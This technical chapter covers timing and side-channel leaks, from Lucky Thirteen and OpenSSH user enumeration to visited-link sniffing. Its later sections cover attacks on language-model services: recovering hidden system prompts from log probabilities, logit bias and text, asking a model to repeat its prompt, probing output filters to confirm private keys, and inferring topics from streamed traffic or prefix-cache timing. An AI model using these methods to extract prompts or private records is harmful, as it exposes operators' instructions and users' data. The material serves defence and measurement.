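Adding random delays does little against Lucky Thirteen, since an attacker can average them out. AlFardan and Paterson instead changed OpenSSL to perform the same number of hash rounds whatever the padding. This shrank the gap between the medians in their first experiment from 2.5 to 0.32 microseconds, and 128 sessions now gave a success rate of only 68%. The gap also reversed direction. They attributed this to a function call that was made for only one kind of message and had taken too little time to notice beside the extra hash rounds.

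OpenSSL's own patch went further and took around 500 lines of new code. Mbed TLS, a library for small devices, later needed a fix for a variant of the attack that an observer on the same machine could use. According to the change log from Trusted Firmware, which hosts the library, such an observer could time the MAC computation exactly by watching the processor's cache, which stores recently used data, and then carry out the usual Lucky Thirteen attacks.

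| Stage in TLS | What an attacker could still use | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate codes for the two errors | The code itself, in a readable log | None needed |
| One code, but no MAC check after bad padding | Time to compute the MAC | About 2 milliseconds, with the longest messages |
| MAC check in every case | Number of hash rounds | About 2.5 microseconds, for messages at least four rounds apart |
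| Equal number of hash rounds | Small costs elsewhere in the code | 0.32 microseconds, for the same messages |

The differences come from different machines and message lengths, so the table shows the order of the repairs more reliably than their exact effect.

### Removing the construction in TLS 1.3

All these repairs kept the order of steps that caused the problem. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) says that authentication should always come after encryption, and that TLS used the wrong order in CBC mode.

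TLS 1.3, which replaced version 1.2 in 2018, dropped CBC mode and allows only authenticated ciphers, which were optional in TLS 1.2. These ciphers combine encryption with the check for tampering. According to Dierks and Rescorla, decryption returns either the plaintext or a single error. A TLS 1.3 sender may still add padding to disguise a message's length, but the receiver processes the padding only after the whole message has passed the check. An altered message fails regardless of what its last byte would have been, so the timing of the failure doesn't reveal whether the padding was valid.

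The change also removes an assumption from the security argument. In 2011 Paterson and two other researchers proved TLS's older construction secure, assuming an attacker could not tell why a decryption failed. Lucky Thirteen did not invalidate the proof, but it showed that real servers did not meet this condition. Authenticated ciphers may still leak information through timing. AlFardan and Paterson recommended them for the long term but could not rule out errors in the code, and in 2013 they knew of no detailed study of such leaks in TLS.

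### Known and unknown accounts

A log-in page reveals who has an account if it shows "no such user" for unknown names and "wrong password" for known ones. At the clinic's patient website, that could reveal who is a patient. The usual remedy is to give the same reply in both cases. But the timing can still reveal who has an account if the server rejects unknown names immediately, because checking a real account takes longer. The server has to compute a password hash, which is slow by design to hinder guessing.

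OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers, tried to prevent this by checking the password against a fake account, written into its source code, when someone gave an unknown name. According to LWN's *openssh* (2016), the fake account used a hash based on the Blowfish cipher, while real accounts on many systems used SHA-256 or SHA-512. When an attacker sent a password of about 10 kilobytes, the server took longer to check it for a real account than for the fake one. The Blowfish method ignores everything after the first 72 bytes, but the SHA methods process the whole password repeatedly, so a longer password widened the gap.

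Eddie Harari of Verint reported the flaw, which became public in July 2016 as CVE-2016-6210. Debian's *CVE-2016-6210* lists OpenSSH versions before 7.3 as affected. Red Hat's developers concluded that versions 6 and 7 of their Linux distribution were not affected, because a helper program cut passwords to 512 bytes before checking them (*CVE-2016-6210 openssh*, 2016). Their finding concerns the attack with very long passwords. Cutting passwords limits how far an attacker can widen the timing gap, but it does not make two different algorithms take equal time.

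The leak discloses only which account names exist, and CIRCL's *CVE-2016-6210* (2017) rates its technical impact as partial. That rating seems right for a server with a few well-known administrator names, but it understates the harm where the existence of an account is itself secret, as on the clinic's website.

A fake account protects well only if it uses the same algorithm and settings as the real ones. Many systems change their algorithm over the years and convert each account when its owner next logs in, so old and new accounts may take different amounts of time to check, and no single fake can match them all. A tester should therefore time failed log-ins for an unknown name, a recent account and an old one, using both short and very long passwords.

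### Visited links

Browsers traditionally show links to pages the user has visited in a different colour, which the site displaying the links can choose. A site could include links to a thousand other pages and use a script, a small program in the page, to read the colour of each. Claburn, writing for The Register in 2025, described this history sniffing as a 23-year-old attack. If the link to the clinic's page on dialysis had the visited colour, a shop or an employer running the site would learn that the user had visited that page.

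In 2010 browsers began reporting the unvisited colour to scripts for every link, while still showing users the true one. But later studies worked out which links had been visited from the time the browser took to draw them. A script could change a link's destination and watch for a delay. If the link went from unvisited to visited, the browser had to redraw it, and the page could slow the redrawing with elaborate visual effects. Chrome for Developers' *Making :visited more private* acknowledges that various stopgaps slowed such attacks but did not eliminate them.

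Chrome 136, released in 2025, changed the history itself by keeping a separate record of visited links for each site. According to Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 136 beta* (2025), the browser colours a link as visited only if the user has clicked it before from the same top-level site and the same frame origin. The top-level site is the one in the address bar, and the frame origin is the source of the part of the page that contains the link, such as an embedded advertisement. If a user follows a link from a news site to the clinic's dialysis page, the news site will show that link as visited, but a shop where the user has never clicked the same link will show it as unvisited.

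As an exception, a site can show links to its own pages as visited even if the user reached them another way. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 136* justifies this by arguing that a site's operator already knows which of its pages a user has visited. That is convincing if the site recognises its visitors, but less so if a user has deleted the site's cookies and kept the browsing history, because without the visited links the site might not recognise that user.

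In the notation of noninterference, let s(h) be everything a site can learn from its links when the user's history is h. Partitioning aims for

s(h) = s(k) whenever h and k agree on the clicks made from this site and the visits to its own pages.

A browser may still take a different amount of time to draw a visited link than an unvisited one. A site that measures this difference learns about clicks it could have recorded anyway, so the developers did not need to make the times equal.

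Chrome's developers call it the first major browser to make these attacks obsolete. That claim is fair for attacks that use a link's appearance to detect visits to other sites, on the platforms that have the feature. Chrome's *Intent to Ship*, the release announcement, excludes iOS, where Apple's browser engine would have to change, and Android WebView, the component that shows web pages inside other apps. Partitioning also does not address other traces of browsing, such as cached files. In a February 2025 update, the Chrome engineer Kyra Seevers reported that the response from Firefox and Safari had been positive.

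Since 2010, browsers have given scripts a false answer about whether a link is visited, so the shared automated tests for browsers cannot check that partitioning works. Chrome's developers instead rely on internal tests and on people looking at the link colours. Anyone who hides a field from observers should plan another way for testers to see it.

### Equalising the time or removing the dependence

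Equalising works only while every path through the program takes the same time on the machine running it. A new password algorithm or an extra function call can undo it without changing any visible output. Hertzbleed showed that even paths with the same number of processor cycles can take different amounts of time. Removing the dependence is more reliable because the remaining code can be fast or slow without revealing anything new.

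But removal has drawbacks. Partitioning is less convenient for users, since a link they followed from one site no longer looks visited on another. Authenticated ciphers needed TLS 1.2 support at both ends of a connection, and AlFardan and Paterson cite a January 2013 survey in which only 11.4% of 200,000 websites had it. Until support spread, most servers could do no better than equalise their timing carefully.

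Sometimes a developer can remove the event that an observer would time. PolarSSL, now called Mbed TLS, sent no error message by default when decryption failed. AlFardan and Paterson found that this protected it from their attack, although it broke the standard. A log-in service cannot stay silent, because people need to know that they mistyped a password. It could delay every failure reply until a fixed time, say one second after the request. The delay must be longer than the slowest check takes, even when the server is busy, and the extra work may still slow down other requests that an attacker can time.

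### The case for accepting a small residue

To remove the last fraction of a microsecond of timing difference, OpenSSL added 500 lines of complicated code in a critical place, where a mistake could do more harm than the leak. The basic attack on TLS requires breaking millions of connections, which a server can notice. Canvel and colleagues pointed out that the banking systems they knew blocked access after repeated failures and did not rely on passwords alone. An attack that needs 64 hours is also no threat to a secret that expires after an hour.

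These arguments can justify leaving a leak in place, but they depend on how many attempts an attacker can make, how close the attacker can get and whether the delays can add up. The note in the TLS standard assessed the size of the signal without stating these conditions. Lucky Thirteen had its greatest effect where they favored the attacker, in DTLS and on web pages that open connections automatically. Network noise is not a fixed protection either, since an attacker can cancel much of it by sending two requests in one packet.

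A remaining timing difference is therefore acceptable only if it has been measured and the system itself limits the number of attempts. For example, a website might replace a log-in cookie after 500 failed connections, far fewer than the 8,200 per character that the fastest version of Lucky Thirteen for TLS needed. If a better attack needs fewer connections, the operator can see from the recorded figures that the limit has to be lowered too.

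## Hiding prompts and training data: what token probabilities and filter decisions reveal

A server can be rewritten to take the same time whatever the secret is, but a language model's output has to depend on its prompt, because a prompt exists to change the output. A business running a chatbot usually writes a *system prompt*, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text, and it may add private records. The service can withhold all this text and still return numbers computed from it. Even if the clinic's chatbot tells every caller "We open at eight", the probabilities of words it did not write, such as "dialysis", still depend on the patient's record in its prompt.

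Changing one word in a text can affect a language model's next-token probabilities long after that word. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities at increasing distances from the change. A measure of difference that gives most weight to likely tokens can fall to zero, but a bit-by-bit comparison still showed differences. Much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, so a tester who compares only the few most likely tokens can miss it.

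### Why a few thousand numbers are enough

At each step, a model condenses the text so far into a *hidden vector* h, a list of d numbers. It then multiplies h by a fixed matrix that has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. If w(i) is the row for token i, the token's score is

score(i) = w(i) · h,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The model turns scores into log probabilities by subtracting the same amount from each, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

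log p(i) = score(i) − log( the sum, over all tokens j, of e^score(j) ).

Subtracting the log probability of some reference token r removes that shared amount:

log p(i) − log p(r) = ( w(i) − w(r) ) · h.

Every such difference is a fixed weighted sum of the same d numbers. With V = 100,000 and d = 4,096, the model derives 100,000 log probabilities from 4,096 numbers. An observer who has the matrix and 4,097 log probabilities can solve for h and calculate the other 95,903, provided that none of the 4,096 differences used to find h follows from the others. Blanking the log probability of "dialysis" therefore doesn't hide it if enough of the others remain. The published tables of patients had the same weakness, since a reader could work out hidden cells from visible ones.

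Even without the matrix, the observer has 4,096 differences that equal h multiplied by an unknown square matrix. That square matrix is the same for every prompt, so a program trained on enough examples can learn to use the differences as they are. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, call this compression lossless because the 4,097 values determine all the rest. Sixteen steps of output then take about 66,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million. The researchers used 100 more tokens than d and picked them at random, because some tokens have almost redundant rows.

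Compression also reduces how much data an observer has to collect. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimate that an observer needs about 4,600 log probabilities per step, rather than one for each of the 100,277 tokens in the vocabulary.

### Recovering whole prompts from probabilities

The first attempts used a single step. Morris and colleagues trained a second model, an *inverter*, to turn probabilities back into prompts. They trained it on over two million prompts, each paired with the full set of probabilities that Llama 2 7B, an openly available model from Meta, assigned to the next token. The inverter recovered 27% of the prompts kept out of training word for word, and 23% for Llama 2 Chat, the version trained further to hold conversations.

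The inverter's mistakes often involved names. For one prompt about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, it produced a similar question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. It might likewise recover a prompt about a patient correctly except for the name of the disease.

The inverter also needed nearly all the probabilities and did badly with only the highest ones. But returning only a few gives little protection if the service offers a *logit bias*, as many do. This setting lets customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token. The smallest increase that makes a token the model's first choice equals the gap between its score and the highest score. Morris and colleagues showed that an observer can measure these gaps with repeated requests and rebuild the full set of probabilities.

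Nazir and colleagues used their compression to give an inverter many steps of output at once. They assumed an observer who can get the log probabilities of a fixed set of about d tokens at every step, both for the hidden prompt and for the observer's own prompts. They trained the inverter on the same two million prompts and tested it on prompts like those in training, requests for code, and messages people wrote to test whether a chatbot was helpful and harmless.

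In their best-known result, the new method exactly recovered 60% of the code requests given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for an earlier method that uses only the model's text and 8% for the best earlier method based on probabilities. Most of the improvement came from the extra steps, since the new method recovered only 3% from one step and 60% from 64. A model often repeats or paraphrases its prompt as it writes, and some parts of the prompt affect the output only late in the reply. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" once the model had written "fear".

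The other tests gave lower rates. Exact recovery from Llama 2 Chat was 51% for prompts like those in training and 13% for the helpful-and-harmless messages. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, the best rates were 33% for prompts like those in training, 22% for code and 5% for the helpful-and-harmless messages. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes it harder to invert.

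System prompts were much harder to reconstruct. Reconstructions of prompts from two public collections scored 8 and 11 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences, compared with 79 for ordinary prompts like those in training. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the average overlap in individual tokens to 51% and 44%. Nazir and colleagues do not report how often system prompts were recovered exactly.

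An inverter also works poorly on a model it was not trained for. When the researchers moved theirs from Llama 2 to a Mistral model, token overlap on ordinary prompts was 38%, against 61% for the text-based method. An observer who wants the best results therefore has to train against the target itself. At 16 steps for each of two million prompts, training against GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 150 billion log probabilities. The researchers could run the Llama models on their own machines, but an outside observer would have to buy that output from OpenAI and might well attract attention. The low cost they report is for attacking one prompt with an existing inverter.

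### One unknown value in a known prompt

These recovery rates are for observers who know nothing about the prompt. Recovering a single hidden value is easier when the observer knows the rest of the prompt. The clinic's system prompt may differ between patients only in the condition, and a former employee may remember the wording. If the observer can run the same model, they can try each of the eight conditions and see which one produces the log probabilities that the service returned.

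That comparison needs no inverter and may work with far fewer numbers. Twenty log probabilities give 19 differences, which cannot determine a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers but could easily distinguish eight candidates if the service's figures are stable between runs. The published recovery rates do not measure this task, so the poor results on system prompts are not evidence that a diagnosis inside one is safe. A tester can make the same comparison by changing only the diagnosis and checking whether any returned number changes.

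### What withholding the probabilities achieves

Morris and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the only "foolproof" protection was to return text alone and set the *temperature* to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at 0 it always picks the likeliest. When the picks are random, an observer can estimate the token probabilities by repeating a question many times and counting how often each token appears, but at temperature 0 every answer is the same, so repeating the question reveals nothing more.

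The service would also have to remove the logit bias, because the bias reveals score gaps most directly at temperature 0. Even then, the output text depends on the prompt. An inverter that Morris and colleagues trained on text alone recovered no prompt exactly, but its guesses had an average token overlap of 65% with the originals. "Foolproof" was therefore too strong even on their own evidence, and later methods have recovered some prompts in full from text.

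In tests on Llama 2 Chat by Nazir and colleagues, the older method, using text alone, recovered 21% of the prompts like those in training and 17% of the code requests. The new method, using probabilities, recovered 51% and 60%. Withholding the probabilities thus blocked more than half of the exact recoveries but still left about one prompt in five exposed. Asking a model to repeat its prompt can work better than either method. The best such request extracted 62% of the code prompts from the basic Llama 2, although none of these requests succeeded with Llama 2 Chat.

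In November 2025, Ye, Hu and colleagues improved on the text-based method in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* by using the target model itself to help reconstruct the prompt. The observer therefore needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which are public for open models such as Llama but not for most commercial ones. With Llama 2 Chat as the target, they recovered 10% of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight collections, compared with 4% for the older method. They recovered 0.4% of system prompts exactly, using the replies to eight questions.

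The reconstructed system prompts preserved the original meaning far more often. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used in place of a human judge, compared them with the originals and gave them an average score of 94 out of 100. That matters to a company that wants to keep its instructions from competitors, who can use a good paraphrase. The score is weaker evidence that a name or an account number can be recovered, because a paraphrase may well lose such details.

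Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when different prompts produce the same output. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" both give 2, so no inverter can determine from that answer which sum the user typed. Making the output more random was a weak defence. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowered exact recovery only from 6.9% to 4.6%. Adding noise inside the model worked better, but the setting with the best balance between protection and quality still reduced the quality of the model's ordinary replies by about 8%.

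In *PTP* (July 2026), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues try to recover a prompt from a single text reply, without access to the model's weights. They trained an inverter to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. The inverter learned first from text that the target model had produced from every possible starting token, then from 400 real prompts with their replies. Building the inverter takes many requests, but it can then be used on any number of replies.

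The reported exact recovery rate was 64.8% for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B Chat, tested on 100 short prompts. That figure may count something other than whole prompts, because the average token overlap in the same test was 63.6%. Under the usual definitions, the overlap can't be lower than the exact recovery rate, since every perfectly recovered prompt has an overlap of 100%. The reported rate was 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Exact recovery was also much worse for replies from GPT-4o, which the inverter had not been trained on, though many reconstructions kept the general meaning.

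| Method | What the observer has | Reported exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | All probabilities for one token | 27% for Llama 2, 23% for Llama 2 Chat |
| Nazir and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,200 log probabilities at each of 64 steps | For Llama 2 Chat: 51% on familiar kinds of prompt, 60% on code |
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | Text and the model's weights | For Llama 2 Chat: 10% of user prompts, 0.4% of system prompts |
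| Suhail and colleagues, 2026 | One text reply, after training on the target's output | 65% for Qwen3-0.6B Chat, 17% for Llama 2 Chat (method of counting unclear) |

The studies used different prompts, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. All the target models are small by current standards, and the rates may not hold for the large models behind commercial services. A service that withholds token probabilities still exposes other fields, such as the size and arrival time of each piece of a reply and any reasoning trace the service shows.

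### Which services return log probabilities

Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes how Claude models handle requests written for OpenAI's service. It marks the settings for log probabilities and logit bias as "Ignored", meaning that a program can send them but they have no effect.

Whether OpenAI returns token probabilities depends on the model. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), now archived, describes a setting that returned the log probability of each token in the reply and of up to five alternatives. The current reference page, *Create chat completion*, says that the supported settings vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

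On OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that no reasoning model has offered log probabilities since o1-preview, OpenAI's first. However, a developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* received them from both models with reasoning switched off, though the list was empty when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. A developer in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that requesting 20 alternatives per token worked for GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model.

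Google announced log probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but it seems to have partly withdrawn them since. In 2026, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, found that two new models returned none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that began rejecting requests for log probabilities overnight, and one reply adds that these requests had stopped working on version 2.5 too. Another developer reports that a newer Google interface lacks the log probability settings (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*).

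The forum posts show what individual developers saw on particular days, and they partly conflict, so an operator should send a test request to the exact model and interface in use and repeat it after every upgrade. The operator should separately test whether the interface accepts a logit bias. Nazir and colleagues note that removing this option blocks their attack, and that some services have dropped it while others keep it.

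Developers use log probabilities to judge how confident a model is, so withholding them takes away something useful. The developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted them for sorting items into categories. A business can often keep this use by reading the log probabilities on its own server and not passing them on. The clinic's callers see only what the clinic's program forwards, so the clinic can protect its prompt from them even if its supplier returns every log probability, as long as callers can't read those values in a log.

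### Filters that confirm what they block

A service may also want to hide its training data, which can include private files and other people's copyrighted work. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has offered an optional filter that blocks output matching the code it was trained on. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that such a filter can reveal the data it is supposed to protect.

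If the filter blocks every exact match with the training data, any passage the service writes was not in that data. If the model would have produced a passage but the service doesn't write it, the passage was in the training data. To draw the second conclusion, an observer has to know what the model would have written without the filter. Users who can switch the filter off can compare the two outputs. Others can often phrase a request so that almost any capable model would continue with the passage, and treat a failure to do so as a sign of blocking.

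The researchers used this method to estimate when GitHub had collected Copilot's training data. They sampled changes made over the years to tqdm, a popular open-source program, and checked which ones Copilot would reproduce. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the sampled changes made after October 2021, so those could not have been in the training data. The filter appeared to block near matches as well as exact ones, and the results for earlier changes contained some errors. However, October 2021 matched the known cut-off of other OpenAI models from that time.

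A second experiment measured how much a filter could disclose about a real secret. Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter to simulate one that permanently blocks GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, from repeating its training data. They added 1,000 private keys to it, of the kind used to log in to remote computers. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 requests on average. The keys were too long to guess whole, but an attacker could use the filter to confirm them one token at a time, much like querying a database that accepts partial matches on a hidden column. The attacker also knew how each key file began, because all files of this type open with the same header.

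The models had never been trained on those keys, which existed only in the filter's list, so all the information came from the filter's decisions. *Differential privacy*, the usual mathematical protection for training data, does not help here. It adds noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much, but the filter uses the records directly.

The experiment assumed a filter that matches exactly and an observer who can send hundreds of thousands of requests unnoticed, so a service that limits requests would be harder to attack. The researchers chose Copilot partly because its training data was already public, so their test exposed nobody. The danger is greater for a company that trains a model on its own confidential documents and then adds a filter to stop it quoting them.

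A safer filter blocks by pattern. If it blocks everything that looks like a private key, whether or not the key was in the training data, its decisions don't reveal which keys are real. However, it will also block made-up keys that programmers request as examples. Pattern blocking can't replace a filter against copied code, which has no distinctive pattern. The operator of a copied-code filter can instead keep secret files out of both the training data and the filter's list, so that a match reveals only the use of public material.

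A filter can leak information even if it runs only once, before training. Developers commonly remove duplicate passages from training data because models tend to memorise repeated text. Suppose the filter deletes every copy of a duplicated record, and an observer who can add to the data plants a mislabelled copy of a record that may already be there. If the trained model shows no trace of the planted copy, the filter probably deleted it, which means that the original was in the data.

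In tests on small images, this attack identified 98% of the records that were present and wrongly flagged one absent record in 10,000, an advantage of 0.98. When duplicates were not removed, the best attack in the comparison identified 6% at the same false-positive rate. Differential privacy was again undermined in another experiment. The training method guaranteed that one record could change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, but the measured results implied a factor of at least 1,800 for the system as a whole. The researchers still recommend removing duplicates because leaving them in causes worse leaks in practice.

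### Refusals that depend on the secret

Some services reject requests that resemble earlier ones, which can stop an attacker from sending many slightly altered images to find one that a classifier gets wrong. Because attackers may use several accounts, one published defence compares each new image with those sent by all users. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that anyone can then submit an image and learn from its rejection that somebody else has already submitted it. In their test with 1,000 submitted images and 1,000 others, the rejections separated the two groups perfectly, an advantage of 1. Comparing images only within each account would close the leak, but attackers could then avoid detection by using many accounts.

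Refusals in ordinary language can reveal who is a patient, just as log-in errors can. If the clinic's chatbot answers "I can't discuss that patient's record" about patients and "I have no record of that person" about everyone else, the first reply confirms that the person is a patient. Occasionally refusing to discuss other people too still leaks information. If one name in 50 belongs to a patient, and the chatbot refuses for every patient and for 10% of the rest, a refusal raises the chance that the person is a patient from 2% to about 17%. If the chatbot decides at random each time whether to refuse for a non-patient, a caller can also repeat the question until it replies that it has no record.

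The remedy is to give the same answer in both cases, such as "I can neither confirm nor deny whether anyone is a patient here." For every caller who is not entitled to know, the clinic needs

s(patient) = s(not a patient),

where s covers everything the caller can observe, including how long the reply takes. The decision to refuse must therefore depend on who is asking and what kind of question it is, and never on what the record contains. The same rule repairs the filter that blocks only the patient's actual condition: it has to block every disease name for that caller, or none.

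A uniform refusal withholds harmless answers along with harmful ones. The clinic cannot tell a worried relative that someone was not admitted, or help a person who has received another patient's bill by mistake, until that person proves who they are. It also cannot deny a false rumour. If it says "no, she was never here" about one public figure and gives the standard reply about the next, people will reasonably take the standard reply as a yes. The clinic therefore has to give the standard reply from the start, even when the truth would be convenient.

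An instruction in the system prompt is a weak way to enforce this. If the record is in the prompt, it can affect both the wording of the refusal and its token probabilities. The clinic's program should check the caller's identity and the type of question before it fetches any record, and send a fixed reply if the caller is not entitled to an answer. As with the log-in page, the program has to do the same work for patients and strangers, or the response time could reveal who is a patient.

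## Hiding what streaming and shared caches reveal

A fixed reply hides the patient's record from the caller, but other people can also observe the chatbot. Someone on the network can record the encrypted conversation, and another customer of the same model service can time requests on the machine that processes it. Neither can read the text, but packet sizes, arrival times and waiting times all depend on it.

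### Packet sizes and arrival times

TLS hides what a streamed reply says but not how long each piece is. With the ciphers that web services now use,

size of the encrypted piece = size of the text + a constant.

When a service streams one token at a time, anyone who can see the traffic gets a list of token lengths and the time between tokens. If a patient in a café asks the clinic's chatbot about dialysis, whoever runs the café's wireless network can record that list. An internet provider or a government could do the same.

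In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted pieces of a streamed answer reveal the topic of the question. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times, and tested them on versions of the money-laundering question that they had kept out of training.

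The classifier's score combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. The score, called the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Guessing would score about 50%, because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering.

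Conversations about money laundering are much rarer in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a mix with 10,000 other conversations for each one on that topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of up to 20%, so an observer would find up to a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is much less certain than it sounds. For four of these models, precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. One false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce exactly 10.5%, so "100%" probably means that a test of about this size had no false alarms. Such a test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 800. At that rate, only about 1.5% of the flags would be right at 20% recall. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projection cautiously. But even 1.5% is about 150 times the starting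 rate, which may be enough for a government deciding whom to watch more closely.

### What padding leaves

Random padding adds a string of random length to each piece of a streamed reply before encryption. McDonald and Bar Or recorded replies from GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service with and without padding. It lowered the median score only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

The padding changed the size of each piece but not its arrival time. In the main experiment, an attack using only arrival times had scored up to 82% for this model. The researchers suspect that the accumulated sizes also still carry information. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens and 1,800 bytes of text, and the service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each token. The observer can no longer reliably distinguish "the" from "dialysis" by size. Over 400 pieces, however, the random variations largely cancel out, so the observer can subtract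 the expected total padding and estimate the length of the whole text with a standard error of about 185 bytes, or 10%. The number of pieces also remains visible.

McDonald and Bar Or tried two other defences on the same model as served by OpenAI:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft's service) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every piece |
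| Sending five tokens at a time (OpenAI's service, simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Adding fake packets (OpenAI's service, simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models in the simulation, and the researchers could not explain why it worked less well for GPT-4o mini. But grouping alone is not reliable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent about four tokens at a time and still scored 99%.

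McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes current attacks impractical. That seems reasonable for an observer looking for one rare topic, but less so for one who already suspects a particular person and can watch many conversations. In a larger experiment with 121,111 conversations, their attack also kept improving as they added training data, so 92.9% is not an upper limit. Sending equal-sized pieces at a fixed rate protects better, but it uses more bandwidth and slows replies.

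### Recovering the conversation

Traffic can reveal more than a topic. In *NETECHO*, a preprint from October 2025, Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to reconstruct both the user's prompt and the reply. Their observer has used the same application and collected conversations with their traffic patterns. A language model then drafts text that resembles the conversations whose patterns are closest to the victim's and fits the lengths visible in the victim's traffic. It uses the draft to improve its guess at the prompt.

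On medical and legal applications, the method recovered an average of about 70% of each conversation, as measured by scores that compare characters, phrases and meaning. For medical conversations, the figures were 65% for replies and 80% for prompts. Zhang and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful if its meaning is at least 50% similar to the original, so a detail such as the name of a disease may still be wrong, as with the inverters. The applications also covered a narrow range of subjects, as the clinic's chatbot would, which makes guessing easier.

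According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random length to each streamed piece, as the network company Cloudflare had done after an earlier attack. Other providers had declined to act or had not answered by November.

Zhang and colleagues found less protection in applications built on these services. Only one of the seven common combinations of model service and user interface they examined had a full defence. They also write that OpenAI padded its web chatbot but not its API, the interface for other companies' programs. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI padded its streamed responses, and they cite a change to its programming library that suggests the API was padded too. The two accounts may describe different dates or settings.

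The clinic can check its own system by recording the encrypted traffic. It needs to check both the connection from the supplier to its server and the one from its server to the patient, because padding the first does not protect the second. For short replies, the clinic could drop streaming and send the whole text at once, padded to one of a few standard sizes. The patient would wait a little longer for the first word, but an observer would see only one size and one arrival time.

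### How a prefix cache speeds up a reply

A customer of a model service can learn about other customers' prompts by timing their own requests, and padding network traffic does not prevent this.

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. Its calculations for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so two prompts can share calculations only up to the first token that differs. A *prefix cache* stores these calculations for reuse. If a new prompt begins with text the model has already processed and stored, the request is a *hit*, and the model skips that part and starts its reply sooner. Otherwise the request is a *miss*. The open-source serving program vLLM stores the calculations in blocks of 16 tokens.

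Suppose the clinic's chatbot puts the patient's record at the start of each prompt and shares a cache with other companies. Someone who knows the clinic's template can fill in a name and a condition, send the text from their own account and time the reply. A fast first token suggests that the clinic has recently sent the same record.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) measured when this difference is visible. It grew with the length of the matching text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster processors. It was negligible with a half-billion-parameter model. It also disappeared as the server became busier, because queueing time outweighed the time saved.

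### Delaying the matching reply

To hide a cache hit, a server can hold back the first token until a miss would have produced it. But the model keeps writing in the meantime, so the accumulated tokens come out in a burst. In their preprint *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (November 2026) also found that the gaps between later tokens differ between hits and misses. On an undefended server, a classifier that saw only those gaps scored 0.90 with one model and 0.81 with another. The score is the chance that it ranks a random hit above a random miss, so 0.5 is guessing. Yan and Zhang infer that delaying only the first token would leave this information exposed.

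Their own system, Mirage, delays the whole reply. If token number *i* is ready at time a(i), Mirage sends it at

e(i) = a(i) + Δ,

where Δ is the same for every token in the reply and makes the first one as late as it would be after a slow miss. No burst occurs. In their tests, the classifier that used only gaps fell to 0.53 and 0.63 for the two models.

The delay alone can't explain that fall. Because Δ is constant, it cancels out of every gap:

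e(i) − e(i−1) = a(i) − a(i−1).

A classifier that uses only gaps should therefore do as well with Mirage as without it. Some other difference between the tests must have contributed, so an operator shouldn't rely on these two figures without repeating the measurement.

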